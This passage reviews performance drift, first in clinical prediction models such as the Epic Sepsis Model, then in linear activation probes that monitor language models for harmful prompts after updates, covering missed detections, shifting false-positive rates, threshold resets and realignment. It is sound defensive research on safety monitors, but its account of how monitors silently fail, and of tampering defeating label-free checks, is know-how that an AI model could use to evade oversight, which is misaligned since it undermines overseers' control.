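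*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) repeated the comparison with models that predict death within 30 days of admission. The random forest and the neural network were again less sensitive to changes in case mix. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights was also less sensitive and drifted about as little as the random forest, so drift doesn't depend only on whether a model uses regression or machine learning. Van Amsterdam's proof about case-mix shifts may explain this, since a flexible or well-regularised model may come closer to being right for every input.

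Davis concluded that regression models need more frequent checks, but calibration worsened in every type of model, and the evidence comes from one health system and two outcomes. The models differed in their calibration at different levels of risk, which neither the AUROC nor the overall average would have shown.

### Updating on a schedule or after surveillance

An owner who expects drift can update a model at fixed intervals, or monitor its performance and update it when performance deteriorates. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a test of both approaches by Davis and colleagues. They used a VA model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart or its blood vessels. The test covered 90,295 procedures in the six years after the model was developed. The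 monitoring approach used the selection procedure from the previous section to decide when to update the model and how much to change it.

The main result was the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of injuries that occurred divided by the number the model predicted.

| Strategy | Updates | Observed-to-expected ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.75 (0.74 to 0.77) |
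| Annual retraining | Five retrainings | 0.94 (0.92 to 0.96) |
| Surveillance | One retraining and two recalibrations | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) |

Most of the benefit came from updating the model at all. Annual retraining removed 19 of the 25 points of error with five updates, while surveillance removed nearly all 25 with three. For two of those three updates, the comparison on held-out cases showed that recalibration was enough.

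The VA uses such ratios to compare the quality of care in its 18 regions, and the original model made most regions look better than expected. With the national ratio at 0.75, even a region with 20% more injuries than its patients' condition explained would have a ratio of 0.90 and appear to be doing better than expected. Although surveillance gave better calibration, both updating strategies showed the same 16 regions performing as expected and the same two increasingly falling behind.

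The comparison is encouraging for surveillance, but it covers only one model, and the ratio measures only the average prediction. The comparison also doesn't explain why annual retraining fell short. On any schedule, a sudden change just after an update can go uncorrected until the next one, which is a year later if updates are annual. The earlier study of seven kidney models recommended that the VA respond to periods of rapid drift and not rely on annual or biannual updates alone.

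Monitoring AUROC alone can miss a loss of calibration. *Validation is not enough* follows several clinical AI systems after deployment and finds that their calibration intercepts and slopes drifted substantially while AUROC remained acceptable for long periods. The drift was more closely associated with changes in hospital workflow than with changes in patient demographics or the outcome rate. More missing inputs, slower data and newly unavailable measurements often came before the loss of calibration. An owner can monitor all three without waiting for outcomes, but their association with drift doesn't show how to correct the scores.

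An average over all patients can also hide groups that drift in different directions. *Emerging algorithmic bias* examines this risk in VA models that predict three complications of surgery. Drift in the whole population triggered model updates, but the researchers also checked performance by race and sex every quarter for ten years.

### Corrections that do not travel between hospitals

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere might hope to reuse its correction too. Van Calster's team describes a test of a formula for the risk of dying in hospital from COVID-19, on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The table below gives the average result and the range that would contain a new group's result 95% of the time.

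| Measure | Average | Expected range in a new group |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |

The slope was well below 1 throughout the range. A new hospital could therefore halve the spread of the log-odds before it had any outcomes of its own, which would probably improve the predictions. The average risk was much less predictable. The formula might predict four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many, so the hospital would need local outcomes to set the intercept. It would also need them to measure the AUROC, because recalibration would be of little use if the AUROC were 0.63.

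Models can rank patients less accurately at new hospitals for several reasons. Researchers tested 104 models of cardiovascular disease on data from clinical trials, and the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68. About a third of the loss therefore came from the trial patients being more alike, and new weights could not have recovered that part. For the acute coronary syndrome formulas in the previous section, the mix of patients explained nearly all of the loss.

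A model can also rank patients by features specific to one hospital. A neural network for detecting hip fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78 on held-out images from the hospitals that supplied its training data. When the researchers compared fractures only with non-fractures in patients matched on characteristics such as age and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the request, it dropped to 0.52, close to chance. Much of the network's apparent skill came from patterns in who gets scanned, where and how urgently. These patterns could be completely different at another hospital, and if the network were refitted there, it might only learn that hospital's patterns. The matched comparisons revealed this problem, which neither a calibration curve nor the ordinary AUROC could have done.

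### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression with the same weights at every hospital. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at Michigan measured 0.63 on about 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019.

At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of the others. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but raised many more false alarms. If the scores in each class followed the bell-shaped curves of the earlier examples, a model with an AUROC of 0.63 that caught 60% of sepsis cases would also flag about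 40% of patients without sepsis, and recalibration could not improve that trade-off.

The model also did poorly outside Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 11 evaluations and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the highest was below Epic's lowest figure. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of stays, had the two lowest values. Prevalence by itself does not change the AUROC, but hospitals with more sepsis probably treat sicker patients overall, and very sick patients without sepsis can look much like patients with it.

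Epic and the Michigan team measured different things, so the whole gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures should not be attributed to distribution shift. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

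University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation there, in which the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. For the same evaluation of some 77,000 patients, Patel's team lists an AUROC of 0.62. The hospital, the patients and the model were the same, so the difference could arise without any shift, and it is even larger than the one between Epic and the first Michigan study. Antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Counting such a rise improves the AUROC, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

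Diagnosing the failure therefore required two checks. The AUROC on local outcomes showed that recalibration alone would not fix the model. Evaluating only the predictions that came early enough to be useful then showed that the model had learned the wrong target. An owner in this position needs better labels before retraining, because refitting on the old billing codes could reproduce the fault.

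### Version 2 and local training

In 2022 Epic replaced the regression with a set of decision trees and allowed hospitals to fine-tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had fine-tuned it first. The old version kept running in the background, so both models scored the same patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version was better at every site.

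The team set a separate threshold at each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

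Local training did not put the scores on a common scale. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system that also trained the model locally, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases and flagged 19% of other visits. Each hospital has to choose a threshold from its own data, even after retraining.

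Re-setting the thresholds also distinguishes a difference in score scale from a difference in how well the model separates cases with and without sepsis. If the sites had differed only in scale, equal detection rates would have brought equal false-positive rates. Michigan's false-positive rate was still four times MetroHealth's, so the model separated the cases less well at Michigan. This does not prove that Michigan's weights were worse, because Michigan also had the largest share of sepsis cases that began after the emergency department, and sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis that a patient arrives with.

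*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect within the Boston system. One locally trained model predicted sepsis in the next eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The model-based AUROC benchmark from the previous section could show how much of such a difference comes from case mix, but the scores would first need recalibration because they are not probabilities.

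It is unknown how much of the improvement over version 1 came from local training, because all four health systems had fine-tuned the model and there was no untuned version for comparison. Epic had also changed the algorithm, some of the inputs and the definition of sepsis, which went from billing codes to Sepsis-3, a set of clinical criteria that combines signs of infection with organ damage. Wong's team used Sepsis-3 to judge both versions, but only the new one had been trained to predict it. Alerts from the new version were also live during the study and could have influenced which patients received the tests and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis, though the rate of sepsis did not change. To isolate the benefit of local training, a hospital could run the untuned model, a recalibrated copy and a fine-tuned copy on the same patients without showing clinicians the alerts.

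The AUROC can change substantially with the definition of sepsis. Dutta's team compared the same scores from 198,494 visits against three definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. They ran the model silently, so its alerts could not affect the diagnoses. They checked for drift weekly over nearly six months and found none, but they tracked only ranking and precision. Gradual miscalibration like that of the VA models would not have shown up in the AUROC.

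Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour when no blood count was available. They therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases depending on the site. At Michigan the figure was 30%, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of all cases. Recalibration or retraining can help the excluded patients only if the blood count arrives sooner or the model learns to do without it. As of August 2025, 95 organisations were using version 2, and more than 100 still used version 1.

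### A model that lost its ranking abroad and one that kept it

In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a neural network on a public American dataset of intensive-care stays to predict sepsis within the next six hours. They then applied it, without retraining, to BerlinICU, a dataset of 40,132 stays at a large Berlin hospital between 2012 and 2021. At each site, they also set the threshold that caught 80% of positive cases.

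| | American test data | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Alarms per hour, patients with sepsis | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Alarms per hour, patients without sepsis | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Setting the threshold locally restored the detection rate in Berlin but more than doubled the alarms for patients without sepsis. Suppressing repeat alarms for four hours reduced the total but left the Berlin rate more than twice as high, at 0.14 per hour compared with 0.06. The team also recalibrated the probabilities with isotonic regression and described the result as reasonably calibrated, with a Brier score between 0.04 and 0.09 depending on how they counted cases. That score is weak evidence of the model's usefulness, because sepsis occurred in 10.3% of stays and giving every patient a 10.3% risk would score 0.09.

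Some of the fall in AUROC comes from a difference in timing between the two datasets. In the American data, patients without sepsis usually looked healthier as they approached discharge, which made those hours easy to classify. When the team compared patients with and without sepsis over similar periods of their stays, the AUROC gap between the datasets narrowed from 0.17 to 0.11. The labels also differed because BerlinICU contains no microbiology results, so the team treated at least three days of antibiotics as a sign of suspected infection. Errors in that substitute would lower the measured AUROC even for a perfect model.

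The network also appears to have learned habits of the American hospital. Its inputs recorded which measurements were missing, which depends on when staff order tests. The AUROC for predictions up to 100 hours ahead stayed above chance in the American data but fell towards 0.5 in Berlin. A simple logistic regression trained on the same American data matched or beat the network in Berlin at some prediction horizons, although it had usually done worse on the American data. Do's team proposed fine-tuning or full retraining on local data but tested neither, so it is unknown how much of the lost ranking performance retraining could recover.

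Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, performed much better at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 emergency department visits at another health system, Summa Health. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, and the team concluded that the model's performance carried over with little variation. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, also did about as well in outside evaluations as in Epic's own. Patel and colleagues calculated an average AUROC of 0.79 from the outside evaluations, compared with 0.80 from Epic's.

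Sepsis Watch had an easier task than the Berlin model, because many people who visit an emergency department clearly do not have sepsis. At the Boston hospitals, version 2 of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The results from Summa Health are still good evidence that a model can rank patients well at a hospital that did not train it. When a model does so, there is little reason to refit its weights. Staff at Summa Health would still have to check whether Duke's alert threshold produces an acceptable number of alarms there, because the AUROC does not measure that.

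## Activation probes after the monitored model is updated

After a language model is updated, an unchanged probe applies weights and a threshold chosen for the old model to the new model's activations. It may rank prompts less accurately, or its scores may move across the threshold even if the ranking stays the same. Most studies of probes after model updates report AUROC, which does not reflect the second problem because it measures only ranking.

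### How an update moves a probe's scores

If an update changes a prompt's activations from h to h + d, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by w·d. Activations usually have thousands of dimensions, and only the part of d that points along w affects the score, so an update can move them a long way without changing the score much. If w·d is the same for every prompt, all the scores shift equally and the ranking of prompts stays the same, but the ranking can change if w·d differs between harmful and benign prompts.

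In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. The probes were then applied unchanged to a chat version of each model and to a reasoning version trained on another model's worked answers. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°. If this were the only change and the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, a probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the available separation after a 30° turn. On the reasoning versions, the probes kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that part of the turn was perpendicular to their weights. Across all eight new models, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

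A small shift in activations along a probe's weight vector can do more damage than a larger shift perpendicular to it. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral base model for 25 steps, either on general instructions or on examples of safe and unsafe answers. Safety training moved the average benign prompt's activations less than twice as far as general training, but roughly fifty times as far along the probe's direction. Even so, the movement after safety training was only about 2° from perpendicular to that direction. Across the layers tested, a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign prompts missed that rate by an average factor of about 10 after safety training, compared with 1.6 after general training. Training for 100 or 400 steps did less damage than training for 25. Shire and Kim ran each kind of training only once, so another run might give different figures.

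### How often probes lose their ranking

Duan tested probes on two chat models, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The probes had four tasks: detecting harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained five versions of each probe at each of six depths in each model, then applied them unchanged after up to twelve kinds of update, for a total of 2,520 test conditions.

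| Update | Conditions | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights without changing the originals, and merging adds them to the originals. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model. LoRA damaged almost exactly the same probes whether or not Duan merged the weights, so the damage came from the training and not from how the model was run. Duan suggests that quantisation does little harm because it is meant to keep the model's outputs the same, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint.

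The four tasks differed greatly. The next table pools all the updates, a third of which were quantisation.

| Task | AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
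| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

The privacy probes started with the lowest AUROC. Two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning also taught the model to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations those probes rely on. The high-stakes probes lost little AUROC but lost more detection at a 1% false-positive rate than any other group. That detection figure is rough because each task had no more than 150 benign test prompts, so a 1% rate allows at most one false positive.

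*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, from Qualcomm, applies Duan's design to fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse. The AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10 on two sizes of Qwen2.5. The probes used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words. Duan's most stable task also came from XSTest, so a task that is stable after updates in one study may not be in another, even on the same model. Quantisation can also do harm, lowering AUROC by 0.023 to 0.036 on the smaller model, though by only 0.002 to 0.003 on the larger one.

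Other studies, including Tsatsos's, found much smaller losses, and the way a developer builds a probe may explain part of the difference. Duan trained each probe on at most about 600 prompts and used fixed depths. Shire and Kim trained theirs on 3,200 prompts and chose the depth and the penalty on large weights that gave the best ranking on the old model. At that depth, no released update changed the AUROC by more than 0.006. At other depths, the AUROC fell by as much as 0.106, or 0.157 with a weaker penalty. In the hospital comparisons, a regression with such a penalty also drifted less than one without it. But the studies also differ in models, prompts and amount of training, and Shire and Kim could not separate these causes.

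Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update was tested. When an owner could recheck only 30% of the probes, choosing them by these predictions caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler rules did. When the language model itself was new, the predictions were only slightly better than past averages, which is unsurprising with just two models to learn from. Duan recommends using them to decide which probes to recheck first, not to replace rechecking.

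### Whether the signal survives

The updated model's activations usually still distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, even when the old probe no longer does. In 42 of Duan's conditions, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Tsatsos trained new probes on all eight successor models, and each ranked prompts better than the original probe had on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052.

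*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for OLMo 3, a family of models whose developer publishes versions from each stage of training. The probes classified statements as true or false. At every number of training labels tested, their error was higher on the base model than on any version that had gone through post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) also finds that safety-trained models separate harmful and benign prompts better than their base versions do.

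Refitting a probe requires labelled data. If the probe detects harmful requests, its owner can reuse the old labelled prompts, because updating the model does not change the requests in them. The owner only has to run the prompts through the new model and refit the probe's weights.

Labels that describe the model's behaviour can go out of date after an update. If a probe predicts whether the model's answers will be unsafe, someone has to label any answers that change. A probe that detects harmful requests also does not measure whether the model still refuses them. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) cites work by Kadadekar in which compressing models to 4 bits cut refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points while output quality held up. Probes were weak detectors of that damage.

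### False-alarm rates that move while the ranking holds

Shire and Kim trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They left the probes and thresholds unchanged while the underlying model went through a publicly released update. Their 18 main cases cover 16 updates. In nine cases, the models before and after the update both received plain text, and all but one of these updates turned a base model into a chat model. In the other nine, chat models received prompts in their usual chat format. The table gives seven of the 18 cases.

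| Update | Input | False-positive rate multiplied by | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | Plain text | 17.4 | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | Plain text | 6.8 | 41% to 68% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | Plain text | 3.2 | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | Plain text | 1.6 | 37% to 43% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
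| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | Plain text, then chat | 5.9 | 71% to 90% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | Chat | 1.05 | 83% to 84% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | Chat | 0.055 | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine plain-text cases and two of the nine chat cases. It fell by more than half in one chat case and stayed between half and double its old value in the remaining seven cases. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. Under Duan's criteria, a probe needs attention if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, and none of the 18 probes met either condition.

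In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives a 17.4-fold increase because it averages the ratio over 1,000 random divisions of the benign prompts.) If 1% of traffic were harmful, correct alarms per 10,000 prompts would rise from 40 to 79, and false alarms from 100 to about 1,500. The share of alarms that were correct would fall from 28% to 5%. Detection improved in all ten cases where false positives at least doubled, so the main drawback in those cases is extra work for reviewers and more blocking of harmless requests.

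The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's chat model had the opposite effect and made the probe too permissive. Detection fell from 74% to 37%, and the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value. On the same traffic, alarms would drop from about 173 per 10,000 prompts to 42, and the share of alarms that were correct would rise from 43% to 87%. An owner who watched only the alarms would think the monitor had improved, even though it was missing more than twice as many attacks. This happened in one of the 18 cases, too few to say how common it is.

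The plain-text and chat cases differ in both the kind of update and the input format, so it is unclear which difference explains their different failure rates. Two other comparisons suggest that the kind of update matters. The later training steps of OLMo 2 and a similar model, Tülu 3, multiplied the false-positive rate by only 0.78 to 1.06. *The Base Case*, an anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim describe, tested probes on successive versions of OLMo 3 and of Apertus, another open model. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, it found that rankings stayed stable while the false-positive rate drifted, and that the rate changed more after updates to a base model than after updates to a model that had already been post-trained.

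The problem persists at a looser target of 5%, where the false-positive rate at least doubled in five of the 18 cases and still fell by more than half in the permissive case. In the worst case it rose about fivefold, to roughly a quarter of all benign prompts. The failure also occurs with nonlinear probes. When Shire and Kim repeated the plain-text cases with a small neural network as the probe, the false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine.

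False alarms can also increase much more on one group of prompts than on average. When Microsoft's Phi-3 mini was updated to Phi-3.5 mini, the false-positive rate on the main benign prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of the safe prompts in XSTest, even though the AUROC on those prompts barely changed. Tsatsos's probes, which used the default threshold of 50%, flagged 29% to 42% of another set of alarming but harmless prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning versions.

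### Estimating the new false-positive rate

An owner who has kept the benign prompts that set the threshold can score them again with the updated model. Shire and Kim asked how much of the change in the false-positive rate comes from changes in the mean and standard deviation of those scores. Their two-moment model takes each benign prompt's old score s and predicts the new one as

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

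where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities afterwards. The share of predicted scores at or above the old threshold is the predicted false-positive rate.

They recorded their predictions in advance, then tested the model on 63 combinations of update and layer in the chat cases. It predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of them, compared with 46 for a version that used only the change in the mean. In the 22 combinations where the rate moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was that accurate in 17 and the mean-only version in 9. Updates therefore change the spread of the scores as well as their mean, so an owner cannot always repair the threshold by subtracting the change in the mean.

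The two-moment model explains a change in prompts that the owner has already scored. To turn it into a warning for other prompts, Shire and Kim assume that benign scores follow a normal distribution and calculate

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

where T is the threshold and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The denominator estimates the false-positive rate before the update and the numerator estimates it afterwards. The estimated-rate check warns the owner if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For a 1% threshold, a 20% wider spread with the same mean gives a G of 2.6, so a modest change in spread is enough to set it off.

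They compared this check with three others on 156 combinations of update and layer from the plain-text cases. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate on separate benign prompts had at least doubled or at least halved. On average, about 103 of the 156 were damaged.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 0% |
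| Estimated rate (G) | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores before and after the update. It detected the most damage, but it also responds to changes among scores far below the threshold, which affect no decisions. Its false alarms would matter more to an owner whose updates were mostly harmless. If one update in five did damage, about 69% of warnings from the estimated-rate check would be correct, compared with 35% from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

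Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula. With 1,000 prompts or more, an owner can therefore count prompts instead of assuming a normal distribution. With only 200, about two lie above a 1% threshold, and the formula distinguished damaged from undamaged combinations better than the count because it uses every score. The formula still missed most of the damage when Qwen2.5 changed from base to chat model, where an average of about three layers were damaged and it found only one.

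Comparing the two models' activations directly is a poor substitute for testing the probe on the updated model. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, activation similarity was at least 0.993 at every layer on a standard measure where 1 is a perfect match, yet the false-positive rate tripled. Tsatsos likewise found no clear relation between how far the safety direction rotated and the change in AUROC. Varshney adds that sampling error alone can make two estimates of the same direction look different.

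### Re-setting the threshold on stored prompts

The same stored prompts can be used to correct the threshold. In all nine plain-text cases, moving the threshold to the score that 1% of these prompts reached after the update brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

A single threshold reset is less precise than these averages suggest. With 1,000 prompts, only about ten score above a 1% threshold, so the true rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points and could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.14 points.

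Resetting the threshold to restore the false-positive rate does not necessarily restore detection. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update, 79% after it with the old threshold, and 35% with the new threshold. On a second dataset, detection rose from 71% to 89% after the same update, then fell to 63% with the new threshold. Detection had risen after the update because the probe was flagging far more prompts of every kind. In the other seven cases, detection with the new threshold was close to its original level or higher.

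AUROC can barely change when such losses occur. It fell by only 0.006 in the worst Mistral case, so the owner has to run labelled harmful prompts through the new model to detect them. About 100 prompts are enough to detect a fall like the one from 74% to 37%, but not one from 40% to 35%.

*The Base Case* found that resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the benign prompts came from the same population as those used to set the original threshold. The monitor's owner therefore cannot use just any harmless text for the reset.

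Restoring the old alarm rate on unlabelled live traffic is less reliable. It worked well in the plain-text cases while the share of attacks stayed at 1%. When Shire and Kim raised that share to 5% after the update, detection dropped to 20–32%, depending on the case.

Another label-free repair re-estimates the mean and standard deviation that the probe uses to standardise activations. It worked fairly well on a set of prompts that was half harmful, like the training data, with false-positive rates 1.0 to 1.7 times the target. On traffic that was 1% harmful, the rates were 5 to 24 times the target, and the repair was worse than no repair in eight of nine cases. The probe's constant term is set for an average input midway between harmful and benign. When nearly all the prompts are benign, the new average lies among the benign ones, so the probe scores ordinary prompts as too harmful.

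Tampering with an update or the stored prompts can defeat checks that use no labels, so an owner also needs labelled harmful examples.

### What realignment restores

Duan tried realignment, which maps the new activations back towards the old ones, on 216 combinations of model, probe, update and layer. In 105, the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need repair. Realignment repaired the remaining 111 without labels. Privacy probes accounted for 51 of these, and their best AUROC after realignment was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The best AUROC for harmful-request probes was 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before. Fitting the map to mismatched prompts, or replacing it with a random rotation, made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching old and new activations.

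Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. This is a low bar, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.60 would pass at 0.71, although the typical repair did far better. More importantly, the criterion does not involve a decision threshold, and Duan did not report any probe's false-positive rate at its pre-update threshold.

Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate after realignment. They tried two kinds of map on 27 updates: the nine plain-text cases, the nine chat cases and nine fine-tuning runs of their own. One was a ridge regression, which can stretch and mix the activations but penalizes large coefficients. The other was a Procrustes map, which can only shift, rotate or reflect them. Every probe kept an acceptable AUROC with either map. But with the threshold unchanged, the false-positive rate missed its target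 by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates with ridge regression and in 13 of 27 with Procrustes.

These results are consistent with Duan's. Duan's 111 probes had lost their ability to rank prompts, and realignment restored it. Shire and Kim's probes had kept that ability, so realignment could help only by returning the scores to their old scale. A map can preserve the ranking without restoring the scale. Suppose it keeps the average benign score the same but narrows the spread by 10%. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts will now flag only 0.5%.

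Ridge regression should narrow the spread of benign scores somewhat, because the fitted map predicts the old activations from the new ones and leaves out whatever it cannot predict. This narrowing is probably not the whole explanation. After a Procrustes map, the mean and spread of the benign scores predicted the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every test. After ridge regression on the released updates, they did so in only about 60% of tests, so the map must also have changed the shape of the distribution.

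If the probe's AUROC on old labelled prompts has not fallen after an update, the probe needs at most a new threshold. If it has fallen, the owner can combine the two repairs by first realigning the activations and then choosing a new threshold from the probe's new scores on stored benign prompts. Realigning without resetting the threshold may leave a probe that ranks prompts as well as before but raises far too many or too few alarms.

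Realignment can also fail to repair a probe. *Fighting the Drift*, another anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim describe, followed probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Most of the gap between the old probe and a refitted one appeared after supervised training. Realignment closed much of that gap, but the realigned probe sometimes did worse than the refitted one, and sometimes worse than the unrepaired one. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which carries probes from one model to another, finds that a closer match between the two models' activations does not mean that a probe will work better. A good fit between old and new activations is therefore not enough evidence that realignment has worked, and the owner should check how well the probe ranks labelled prompts.

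### Probes that are easier to move

The Qualcomm team tested a probe designed to keep working after the monitored model is updated. It represents each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred fixed reference prompts, called anchors, and combines several layers so that it doesn't depend on any single layer staying the same. After fine-tuning, these probes lost 0.001 to 0.012 of AUROC on the larger Qwen2.5 model, while ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.08. On the smaller model, they lost 0.03 to 0.04 and ordinary probes lost 0.08 to 0.10. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model did not reliably reduce the losses and sometimes increased them. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so an owner would still have to check the threshold.

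Anchors also let developers move a probe to a separately trained model. An ordinary probe cannot transfer this way, even if the two models have the same number of activations, because each model arranges its activations differently. When the Qualcomm team moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, the rankings on trivia questions were at chance level. On questions about whether a model's own answer was safe, the average AUROC was 0.64 for ordinary probes and 0.84 for anchored ones.

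Even anchored probes lose accuracy when they are moved to another model. Probes for detecting unsafe answers to one set of prompts had an average AUROC of 0.95 on the model that supplied the training data and 0.86 on other models in the same group. On three models from outside the group, the AUROC was 0.79, 0.63 and 0.58, although these models gave so few unsafe answers that the estimates are imprecise. A probe for predicting whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct scored 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which is close to chance. A new probe trained on that model scored 0.79, so the information was present in GPT-OSS, but using it required new labels from that model.

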